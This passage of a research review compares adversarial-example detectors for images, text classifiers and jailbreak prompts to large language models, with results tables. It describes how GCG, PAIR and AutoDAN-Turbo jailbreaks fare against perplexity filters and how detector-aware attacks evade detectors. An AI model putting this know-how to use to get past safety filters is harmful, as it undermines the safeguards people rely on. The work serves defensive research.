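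The discretised images provide the best support for the hypothesis. Uncertainty scored only 0.67 and 0.68 on them, close to the score from flagging every image. Both scores are lower than against either continuous attack, although the estimated attack sizes lie between those of the two continuous attacks. But the classifier changed along with the input. The network trained on four brightness levels had a top-five accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 90.1% for the other network. Its predictions on clean images were probably also more uncertain, which would cause false alarms. Training both networks to similar accuracy would help show whether the discrete input or the weaker classifier explains the low scores.

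The residue detector mostly does better when the attack changes the input more. Its F1 on images is 0.68 for the smallest attack, 0.78 for the next and 0.83 to 0.84 for the two largest, one of which is continuous. Against the continuous image attack with a limit of 48, it beat uncertainty by 0.83 to 0.81, although Raina and Gales write that it succeeds only against discrete attacks and performs worst on continuous data. On text, they never tried a continuous attack as large as a word attack, which has an l₂ norm of about 50. Matching that norm would take a limit of roughly 0.9, and they used 0.1 and 0.3.

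### The advantage of training on attacks

The residue detector does much better than Mahalanobis distance, even though both use the same kind of vector. Suppose an attack shifts this vector by one standard deviation in each of five directions, always the same way, and leaves the other 763 unchanged. If clean texts form one class with a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The attack adds only 5 on average, so Mahalanobis distance detects it with an AUC of about 54%.

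A linear classifier that has learned the five directions can add up the shifts along them and ignore everything else. The gap between clean and attacked texts is then √5, or 2.2 standard deviations, and the AUC is 94%. The attack is the same in both cases, and the difference in detection comes from having learned the directions. This calculation does not assume that the input is discrete.

Raina and Gales list their method's need for attacked training texts as a limitation. Other detectors trained on attacked texts also do well. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, trained three such detectors. Against attacks on BERT, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked texts) was between 86.4% and 93.8% over six datasets. A trained detector's lead over an untrained one is therefore poor evidence about the effect of discrete inputs.

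A detector trained on attacks may also learn the attacker's vocabulary, as Nguyen-Son and colleagues' language models did. As a partial check, Raina and Gales took the detector trained on synonym swaps in tweets and tested it on an attack that appended three words instead. Its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.84 on the original attack, which suggests it had learned more than a list of swapped words. However, both attacks insert words the writer would not have chosen, so the detector may respond to odd wording in general.

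### Evidence from malware and speech

Computer programs are another kind of discrete input. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) applied Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several other methods to Android malware classifiers. One classifier, DeepDrebin, receives a list of ones and zeros that records which features an app has. The researchers altered 1,100 malicious apps with each of two attacks, which they designed against a separate classifier of this kind.

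Under the stronger attack, DeepDrebin classified every malicious app as harmless, with or without dropout or an ensemble. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label, was 1.000, the worst possible value. This can happen only if practically every dropout pass or ensemble member assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the wrong answer, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

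Under the milder attack, DeepDrebin with dropout still classified 69% of the apps correctly, and its Brier score was 0.245. Li and colleagues don't report an AUC for detecting the attacks, so this result can't be compared directly with those on text. But the inputs were equally discrete under both attacks, so discreteness cannot explain why only the stronger one removed all useful uncertainty.

Speech is continuous, like an image, but varies in length, like a text. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), an attacker added faint noise to recordings of spoken digits so that a recogniser would output other digits. The detector computed the entropy of the network's prediction at each moment and kept the highest value. These are its AUCs and those of two disagreement measures, for the larger of two noise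 levels:

| Network | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 98.9% | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | 99.0% | 99.3% | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.8% | 49.8% | 63.7% |

Entropy worked almost perfectly, even for a single network without dropout. Variable input length therefore doesn't in itself prevent detection, although the recogniser was small and covered only ten digits. Mutual information was excellent for the ensemble but no better than guessing for dropout. At the lower noise level, the AUC of dropout variance rose to 93.7%, while that of ensemble variance stayed at 46.1%. Disagreement between versions of a model can thus be an erratic signal on continuous inputs too.

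### A matched experiment

A fairer test of the discreteness hypothesis would use one text classifier and vary only the attack. It would need to compare attacks of equal size and, separately, attacks with equal success, because those comparisons gave opposite results on the tweets. It should also match the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers across attacks. An experimenter can vary this confidence on text. Most text attacks stop at the first error, but Yoo and colleagues describe a stronger one that keeps moving a text's features closer to those of the wrong class.

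Matching the size still leaves the direction of the change uncontrolled. One way to control it would be to move each word gradually towards its substitute:

h(t) = (1 − t) · h + t · h′

where h is the embedding of the original word, h′ is the embedding of the synonym, and t runs from 0 to 1. Only the end points correspond to real words. If discreteness matters because it forces large steps, the detectors' scores should change steadily with t. If the important difference is that a gradient attack chooses a better direction, even a small t should give different scores from a gradient attack of the same size.

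The image half of the test could also use a single classifier. A network trained on four brightness levels will accept values in between, so an experimenter could run both the discrete and the continuous attacks on it. This would remove the difference in accuracy between the two networks.

Either all of the detectors should also learn from the same attacked examples, or none should. Softmax confidence should be reported in its own column, and AUC would be more informative than best F1. A control group of harmlessly altered inputs would show which detectors respond to any large change.

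A fair comparison would hold attackers who know about the detector to the same rules on both kinds of input. Raina and Gales repeated their text attacks while rejecting any word that triggered the residue detector. The share of film reviews that fooled the classifier fell from 70% to 19%, and the share of tweets from 77% to 23%. On images, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector went from catching every heavily altered picture to catching none once the attacker added a small penalty for distance. This suggests that discrete inputs may help a defender by leaving fewer ways around a detector. But the image attacker optimised against the detector, while the text attacker only discarded words, so their efforts were not equal.

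No replication of the four-way test seems to have appeared by October 2026. Newer text detectors are mostly compared with other text detectors. For example, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, from April 2025, compares its method on SST-2 with detectors that replace, delete or mask words. Such comparisons can show which text detector is best, but not whether an image detector would do better if text were continuous.

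## What the test examples reveal about the detectors

A text detector's score depends partly on which adversarial texts the test contains. Many of the texts in the experiments above lie so close to the decision boundary that softmax confidence is enough to detect them. Others are not adversarial examples, because the attack changed their correct label. Yin and colleagues examined both problems in 2022. When they made attacks continue past the boundary, dropout variance performed much better relative to softmax confidence than it had on ordinary attacks.

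### Why attacked texts lie near the boundary

Attacks such as TextFooler stop as soon as the predicted label changes, which usually leaves the text just over the decision boundary. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a post says the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock". The classifier gave the post's original label a probability of 100%. Replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the prediction to the wrong label, but with a probability of only 57%. When the search continued and also replaced "still" with "again", that probability rose to 95%.

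Early stopping is only one reason for the clustering. The attack in *HQA-Attack* (2024) starts with a text that already fools the classifier, restores as many of the original words as it can, and then makes the remaining changes closer in meaning to the original. Both steps move the text closer to the boundary. An attacker who wants a near-copy of the original therefore tends to end up with a text that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence.

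Yin and colleagues checked whether RDE, the density detector, depended on texts being close to the decision boundary. They compared the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the texts RDE caught and those it missed. The gap was fairly small on average for the caught texts and often large for the missed ones. RDE was mostly finding texts near the boundary, which softmax confidence can do without a density model.

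### The far-boundary test

To make far-boundary examples, Yin and colleagues kept the attacks' other rules and added one condition:

p(wrong label | x*) ≥ ε

The search continues until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least ε. This threshold was set to 0.9 for SST-2, AG News and Yelp and to 0.7 for SNLI, so that average confidence would be about the same on adversarial texts as on clean ones.

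The table shows each detector's true positive rate against TextFooler attacks on BERT, at a false positive rate of 10%. DIST is the nearest-neighbour detector, and FGWS is the detector that replaces rare words.

| Detector | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, far-boundary | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 56.7% | 26.8% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 46.3% | 43.1% |
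| DIST | 64.0% | 20.7% | 37.2% | 27.2% |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 44.1% |
| Model uncertainty alone | 51.9% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Neighbourhood uncertainty alone | 60.6% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| ADDMU (both uncertainties) | 67.1% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 53.6% |

On SST-2, softmax confidence and RDE lost about half of their detections, while ADDMU's true positive rate fell by only 5 points. That 5-point figure is uncertain. The far-boundary test had only 295 adversarial sentences, so the rate has a standard error of about 3 points. A second table in the paper also reports 59.4% instead of 62.0% for what appears to be the same test.

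ADDMU's TPR fell in some settings, by 15 points on SNLI and from 73.3% to 50.5% against TextBugger on SST-2. The SNLI drop comes from neighbourhood uncertainty, whose TPR nearly halved. Model uncertainty alone detected 60.2% of the far-boundary examples on SNLI, more than the combined detector did.

The same pattern appears across all 16 combinations of attack and dataset for BERT:

| Detector | Average TPR, ordinary | Average TPR, far-boundary | Average AUC, ordinary | Average AUC, far-boundary |
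|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.4% | 46.8% | 87.1% | 81.3% |
| RDE | 63.6% | 45.2% | 87.0% | 82.9% |
| Model uncertainty alone | 66.2% | 66.4% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| ADDMU | 73.5% | 65.8% | 90.7% | 88.9% |

Model uncertainty did almost as well on far-boundary examples as on ordinary attacks. Its AUC was higher than softmax confidence's in only six of the 16 tests on ordinary attacks, but in all 16 on far-boundary examples, by an average of 7 points. BERT's score also averages over masked copies of the text, so dropout may not explain the whole advantage. For RoBERTa, however, Yin and colleagues used dropout without masking, and it still beat softmax confidence in all eight far-boundary tests, by 3 to 9 points. Its average TPR on RoBERTa did fall under the stronger attacks, from 84% to 69%.

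This is the best evidence so far that dropout variance measures something on text that softmax confidence misses. It also contrasts with Feinman and colleagues' results on images, where an attack that ran well past the boundary lowered dropout variance for 96% of CIFAR-10 photographs. But the text attack was milder, because it stopped at 90% confidence, while the image attack ran for a fixed number of steps regardless of the network's confidence.

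### How much of the shortcut remained

Against TextFooler, softmax confidence distinguished far-boundary texts from clean ones with an AUC of 81.9% on SST-2 and 91.5% on AG News. The AUC would have been 50% if the classifier had been equally confident about both. The far-boundary texts evidently matched the clean ones in average confidence but not in the whole distribution. The search stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, so many attacked texts probably have a confidence slightly above that, while most clean texts are closer to 100%.

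The AG News result supports this. A threshold on softmax confidence that flagged 10% of clean stories caught 82.0% of the far-boundary ones. Every far-boundary story had a confidence of at least 90%, so the threshold must have been above 90%, and nine in ten clean stories were above it. A stricter test would pair each adversarial text with a clean text of the same confidence. Softmax confidence could not then distinguish the two, so any detector that still worked would have to use another signal.

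The additional swaps may also make the texts easier to detect because they make the wording less natural. Perplexity, which doesn't depend on the classifier, had an AUC of 72.4% on ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 and 80.6% on far-boundary ones. Yin and colleagues asked workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts kept the original meaning, and the average on SST-2 fell only from 3.96 to 3.90. But that check covered 50 examples per attack, and odd wording may raise perplexity without lowering the ratings. Some of ADDMU's resilience could come from the same odd wording.

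If adversarial texts lie off to one side of the training data, density should detect them better than softmax confidence does, as an earlier section suggested. On SST-2, RDE fell about as far as softmax confidence did. Many far-boundary texts must therefore have moved into regions that look normal for the wrong class, a possibility Feinman and colleagues had anticipated for images. On SNLI, however, RDE caught 43.1% of the TextFooler examples, compared with 26.8% for softmax confidence.

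Masking a few words seems to be enough to move many of these texts out of the dense regions. When Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's density over randomly masked copies of each text, its average TPR on far-boundary examples rose from 45% to 54%. On Yelp with TextFooler, it rose from 31.5% to 61.5%.

Yoo and colleagues had already run a similar test on RDE, using attacks on IMDB reviews that continued past the boundary. RDE's AUC fell by about 3 points for BERT and 5 for RoBERTa. This is close to the 5-point fall in Yin and colleagues' SST-2 test, from 86.5% to 81.5%, although the effect there looks larger when measured by TPR, which halved.

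### Weaker, but not worse than random

Random guessing would score an F1 of about 0.17 at this false positive rate. Yin and colleagues assume it would score 0.50, and so describe RDE and DIST as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. RDE's lowest F1 in the 16 far-boundary tests on BERT was 0.30, and its AUC never dropped below 72%.

Softmax confidence fell to chance level once, when it caught 10.2% of far-boundary examples from the Pruthi attack on SNLI at a false positive rate of 10%. RDE also had a result at chance, but against ordinary TextFooler attacks on a BiLSTM, the older and smaller network. Its F1 of 0.156 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 9%. Far-boundary examples cannot explain that failure, and RDE did better against them on this network, with an F1 of 0.24.

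### Attacks that changed the correct label

Yin and colleagues suspected that some of ADDMU's misses were not mistakes. They asked crowd workers to label attacked SST-2 and Yelp texts as positive or negative, with three workers per text. The table gives the share of texts whose sentiment had changed according to the workers, separately for those ADDMU caught and those it missed.

| Dataset and attack | Sentiment changed, caught | Sentiment changed, missed |
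|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

The texts whose sentiment changed are not adversarial examples, because the classifier's new label is right. *TCAB* describes a similar case, in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

If the relabelled texts are typical of the test sets, the detection rates can be roughly corrected for attacks that changed the sentiment. ADDMU caught 45.9% of the BAE attacks on SST-2. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that about 39% of all those attacks had changed the sentiment. Leaving them out raises ADDMU's TPR from 46% to about 65%. The same correction for TextFooler on SST-2 raises it from 67% to 74%. The gap between the two attacks therefore shrinks from 21 points to 9, which removes most of BAE's apparent advantage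 in evading detection.

Readers also disagree with dataset labels on unaltered texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and attacked reviews from three sentiment datasets. The readers' labels matched the dataset for 88.8% of the originals, so about 11% disagreement is normal. Disagreement was close to that level for the BAE texts that ADDMU caught (13.6%), but much higher for those it missed (59.7%).

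Their results for individual attacks are consistent with the relabelling. Readers gave the dataset's label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly lower than the rate for the original texts. For BAE's texts the rate was only 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, and a word that fits the gap can easily have the opposite meaning, as when "bad" replaced "bright". Across all nine attacks in the study, readers gave the dataset's label to 71.9% of the texts.

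People have similar trouble when they choose the words themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants fooled a classifier with word swaps about half the time, but other readers found that only 58% of the successful texts kept their sentiment. Valid adversarial examples are harder to make on text than the attacks' success rates imply. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas faint pixel noise rarely changes what an image shows. Some of the low detection scores on text may therefore come from errors in the test sets, and comparisons with images should allow for them.

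The workers labelled only ordinary attacks, not far-boundary ones. A search that must reach 90% confidence may sometimes change the text's actual sentiment, and a detector would then be right not to flag it. The ratings of meaning can't show how often this happens, because a change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label. In one far-boundary news story, Cisco promises to invest over five decades instead of five years, which changes the meaning but not the topic that the classifier has to identify. In a film review, changing a single adjective can matter much more. Relabelling the far-boundary texts would show how many of the lost detections were real failures.

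### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors that scored well on images became much less effective once attackers knew about them. The far-boundary test gives only a limited idea of how ADDMU would fare against such attackers, because the attacks in that test raised softmax confidence without taking ADDMU's scores into account. Yin and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at ADDMU.

Yoo and colleagues considered an attacker with full knowledge of RDE. The attacker could evade it, but the adversarial texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. The researchers argue that a human reader or a different kind of detector could catch these texts. This is plausible for film reviews that somebody reads, but less reassuring for a system that processes thousands of texts that nobody reads.

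They also tried to improve RDE's detection of attacks that continue past the boundary. They used 80 adversarial texts that RDE had already detected to adjust the classifier in five small steps, making it less certain about such texts. RDE's AUC on RoBERTa rose from 92.9% to 94.5% against the stronger TextFooler attack, without reducing ordinary accuracy. They did not report whether an attacker who knew about the adjustment could get around it.

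### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. His theorem concerns a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier detects attacks robustly on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the correct label. From any such detector, one can build an ordinary classifier that resists attacks at distance ε/2:

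1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of x′.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct by assumption. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's guarantee covers it and its label is also correct.

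The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000. The receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because two flips never turn one code word into the other. But it can correct only one flip, by choosing the closer code word. A code that detects twice as many errors as another corrects need not be any better, and Tramèr shows that the same holds for detectors and classifiers.

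A reverse theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. It may reject more clean inputs than the original classifier got wrong, so the conversion does not preserve ordinary accuracy.

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published image detectors. For each, he estimated the share of inputs on which it was robust at ε and compared this with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier at ε/2. In 12 cases the detector implied a better classifier than any that existed at the time. Four of the detectors will be familiar from earlier sections:

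| Detector | Signal | Dataset | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Density and dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | LID | MNIST | At least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | Class scores under noise | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |

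Tramèr thinks the claims for these detectors were probably too strong, mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, though the detectors might contain an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

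Even for images, the theorem is limited because the search in step 2 is a hard optimisation problem, which generally makes the resulting classifier too slow to use. A practical detector might therefore exist without a practical classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody has found a way to gain robustness from slow computation. He also points to growing evidence that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers, and his construction needs no additional data.

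The theorem is harder to apply to text because its proof requires a true distance, in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The number of differing words meets this requirement for texts of equal length, but swapping one word can change the correct label, so no classifier could be fully robust under that measure. Text attacks avoid this problem with similarity checks, often based on the cosine between two embeddings, but one minus the cosine is not a true distance. For example, if three embeddings lie at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, each 45° step is about 0.29, or 0.59 in total, while the direct distance from the first to the last is 1. Two small changes could therefore lead outside the detector's guarantee, and the proof would fail.

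The theorem also concerns the worst attack within a given distance, while most text papers report averages over a few fixed attacks. To estimate robust accuracy from such results, Tramèr subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For ADDMU against TextFooler on SST-2, this gives 100 − 10 − 32.9 − 7.6, or about 50%, a figure that applies only to TextFooler. An AUC of 88.8% cannot be converted this way because it does not fix a threshold.

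Newer theory takes computing resources into account. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares attackers and defenders when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, such as a million units against a thousand. It proves that for every classification task a sufficiently small model can learn, at least one of two things exists: an attack that beats every defender with the smaller amount of computing resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker with the smaller amount. The defence may flag inputs as well as classify them. The proof doesn't establish which of the two exists for a task such as judging film reviews.

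Their result does not extend to all generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task for which neither alternative exists when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. No model fixed in advance would be robust on that task, but a defender can still succeed by doing more computation after the input arrives.

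## Uncertainty signals on prompts to large language models

Unlike the classifiers in the earlier sections, which choose one of a few labels, a large language model writes an answer one token at a time. Its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak prompt is an attempt to make it answer such a request anyway. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to detect these prompts with signals similar to those from image research, and many reported excellent scores. But most of them compared harmful prompts with everyday ones, and one group's signal failed when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

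### What changes with a prompt

An adversarial film review is an altered version of a clean review, and both have the same correct label. Some jailbreaks nearly fit this pattern. GCG, an attack from 2023, appends a suffix, usually nonsense, to a harmful request, so the original is the request alone and the correct response to both is a refusal. But a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character has no original. People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

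Fair tests are hard to build because researchers typically take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. Any difference in topic, length or style between the collections can then help a detector tell the two apart.

Uncertainty also takes a different form in a language model than in an image classifier. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A 50-token prompt therefore produces about 50 predictions, which a detector has to combine into one score. None of these predictions directly measures the model's uncertainty about whether to comply.

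Detectors usually measure uncertainty at a position with perplexity or entropy. Only perplexity depends on which token comes next. Suppose a model assigns "tea" and "coffee" a probability of almost 50% each. The entropy at that position is about 1 bit whatever the next word is, but perplexity rises sharply if the word is "gravel".

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) used one as a baseline for their own detector in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with and without the filter. Among these attacks, RS uses random search to change a suffix a few tokens at a time, and I-FSJ combines examples with special system tokens. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo produce readable jailbreaks.

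| Attack | Vicuna-13B, no filter | Vicuna-13B, filter | Qwen2.5-7B, no filter | Qwen2.5-7B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| RS | 89% | 88% | 85% | 71% |
| I-FSJ | 95% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The perplexity filter stops most GCG attacks, because a language model assigns nonsense a low probability, but it has no effect on PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. Perplexity had a similar weakness on film reviews, where it detected awkward wording rather than the attacks themselves.

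*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes using entropy to detect adversarial suffixes that read naturally. An attacker who wants a fluent suffix has to choose among tokens that are plausible under the model, and there are more of these when entropy is high. The detector measures entropy along the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before every user message, and raises an alarm if entropy in the user's message departs from this baseline for a sustained stretch. The method needs no training, and one odd word should not trigger it. However, a long list of names or a poem might, because the baseline comes from a text in a different style.

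### Entropy trends in the middle layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, examined how entropy changes along a prompt, and did so inside the network as well as at its output. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model once and keep the vector for each token at eight evenly spaced layers.
2. Multiply each vector by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vectors into token scores. This shortcut, called the logit lens, gives a provisional next-token prediction at each layer.
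3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, which gives one sequence of entropies per layer.
4. Condense each sequence into a single number and use it as the detector's score.

As they acknowledge, the logit lens can distort the predictions because middle-layer vectors may not suit a matrix meant for the last layer.

They compared simple summaries, such as the average entropy, with measures of trend. One of these, "monotonicity", is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Another is Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of positions, not only neighbours:

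τ = (pairs in which entropy rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

Three invented sequences show how these measures differ. Here falling entropy counts as the harmful direction.

| Entropy at five tokens | Average | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 100% | −1.0 |
| 4, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 4 | 50% | −0.2 |
| 3, 2, 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 75% | +0.2 |

The average does not distinguish them. The third sequence also shows that monotonicity can be high without a matching overall trend, since entropy can fall in several small steps and then rise by the same total amount in one jump.

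The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, which consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful collection with each harmless one gives six pairs. The table shows AUCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each network. The first two columns average over the six pairs, and the last covers only UltraChat against AdvBench.

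| Model | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ | Average entropy, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 79.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 75.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7b | 75.9% | 79.6% | 61.7% |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in how entropy changes, not in its level, and that it is clearest in the middle layers. Average entropy is inconsistent at their main layer, but their appendix weakens the conclusion. At the last layer they probed, average entropy reached 91.2% on Llama and 91.9% on Qwen over the six pairs, within three points of monotonicity. On Gemma, the highest entropy in the prompt reached 84.2% at the main layer, more than either trend measure in the table. These appendix figures may be slightly too high, since none is below 50%, which suggests that they use whichever direction worked better for each pair. Still, on two of the three models,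 a detector might do almost as well without the middle layers.

The method requires labelled prompts but no training. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, so the researchers had to estimate the direction separately for each model. They also chose the layer that did best on average in these same tests. Arguments about missing training data give no reason to expect the trend to reverse from one model to another.

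These tests also probably don't measure jailbreak detection. The harmful collections consist mostly of harmful requests with no disguise to get past a refusal, and nobody checked whether the prompts produced harmful answers. The Llama version is a base model, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass. Nikolenko and colleagues leave models with safety training to future work. They also don't claim to measure model uncertainty, since next-token entropy depends on the ambiguity of language, how the software splits words into tokens, and prompt length.

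### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Nikolenko and colleagues repeated the test with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which cover sensitive subjects in a style similar to harmful requests. One is a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The mean AUC of monotonicity dropped to 34.8% on Llama, 34.7% on Qwen and 43.6% on Gemma.

They attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt. But overlap alone could lower the AUC only to 50%. Against StrongREJECT, the AUC on Llama was 9.0%, so the detector usually ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 91.0%. The two collections therefore still differ clearly in their entropy trends, but in the opposite direction from before.

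Prompt length could explain some of this. If entropy varied at random, Kendall's τ would have a standard deviation of 0.25 over ten tokens and 0.07 over 100, so short prompts reach extreme values more easily. Models may also be less certain near the start of a text, where they have little context, and the start makes up most of a short prompt. The four harmless examples in the appendix are single sentences, and their τ values on Llama lie between −0.64 and −0.69. A detector that mainly responded to shortness would do well when harmful prompts were shorter than harmless ones, but worse than guessing when they were longer. Prompt length would not explain why entropy rises in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with prompt length, topic and perplexity as future work.

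They describe the result as a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most users send routine requests. This is reasonable for average traffic, but the false alarms would fall on people with legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse who needs to dispose of medical waste.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Another "harmless" prompt in the set asks for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials. Such an email could easily be used for phishing, so flagging the prompt is not clearly a mistake. Whether a request like this is harmful depends on who is asking and why, whereas the writer of an ambiguous film review usually meant it to be positive or negative.

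### LID and curvature

LID computed word by word could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, as an earlier section described. Yung and colleagues had much better results with one vector per prompt. Their detector, CurvaLID, works as follows:

1. Train a small convolutional network on harmless prompts only, to recognise which of four collections a prompt comes from.
2. Take the vector that this network produces just before its final step, and estimate the prompt's LID from the distances to its nearest neighbours.
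3. At each of the network's two convolutional layers, compute the average "text curvature" between consecutive words.
4. Give these three numbers to another small network, which learns from labelled examples to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

For consecutive word vectors u and v at an angle θ, the text curvature is

θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

Two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 60°, or 1.05 radians, have a curvature of 1.05. If both had length 4, the curvature would be 2.09. In ordinary geometry, curvature is the change in direction divided by the distance travelled along the curve. Yung and colleagues instead divide by a quantity that shrinks as the vectors get longer. They chose it because common words tend to have shorter vectors, so a change in direction between two less common words should count for more.

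The average LID was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. The full detector caught every adversarial prompt and passed 98.4% of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.2%. LID alone reached 95.8% accuracy, and curvature alone reached about 78%.

The test used 1,200 harmless and 1,319 adversarial prompts. The harmless prompts came from Orca and AlpacaEval (instructions for an assistant), MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). None of these collections was designed to resemble jailbreaks.

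The adversarial prompts are easy to detect in other ways. The 349 GCG prompts appear to share a single suffix, so the detector may have learned to recognise it, as in the spoken English test in an earlier section. Another 300 prompts came from MathAttack, which alters maths problems so that a model gets them wrong. Unlike most jailbreaks, these have clean originals and correct answers. The test did not include the originals, which would have been the natural negatives.

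CurvaLID also reached 99.4% accuracy in a test with harmful prompts in nine languages, including Thai and Swahili. But the harmless prompts came from the same four English collections, so a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would have done just as well.

Some of the controls are more convincing. When Yung and colleagues misspelt one word in every sentence of the harmless prompts, the detector still passed 98.5% of them, so it does not simply react to damaged text. Liu and colleagues' LID experiments on BERT lacked this control. Yung and colleagues also removed the shorter half of the harmless prompts, which left the overall accuracy at 99.0%, although the cut-off was only 106 characters.

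In the most informative control, which used two of the harmless collections for training and the other two for testing, false alarms rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. The convolutional network learns only to tell its training collections apart, so any unfamiliar prompt might get a high LID, whether or not it is harmful. The increase is consistent with this, but 94% of the unfamiliar prompts still passed. Nobody has reported how many of the JailbreakBench prompts would pass.

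CurvaLID is less accurate without adversarial prompts to train on. When Yung and colleagues replaced its last step with two methods that only detect outliers, accuracy fell to about 91%. One missed 16% of the adversarial prompts, and the other flagged 9% of the harmless ones.

Neither version runs the language model it protects, so a prompt gets the same score whichever model receives it. Yung and colleagues see this as an advantage because one detector can serve every model, but it also prevents the score from measuring the target model's uncertainty. They explain the high LID by saying that adversarial prompts push embeddings into rarely visited regions, which resembles the original argument from images. But the embeddings come from a small network that had learned to sort harmless prompts into four collections.

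### Hidden representations and word counts

A more direct approach is to look for jailbreaks in the target model's own layers. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, collected the vectors that a layer produces for every token of every prompt, and stacked them into a three-dimensional array X of prompts, token positions and vector coordinates. They then approximated this array by a sum of 20 simple patterns:

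X ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1, …, 20

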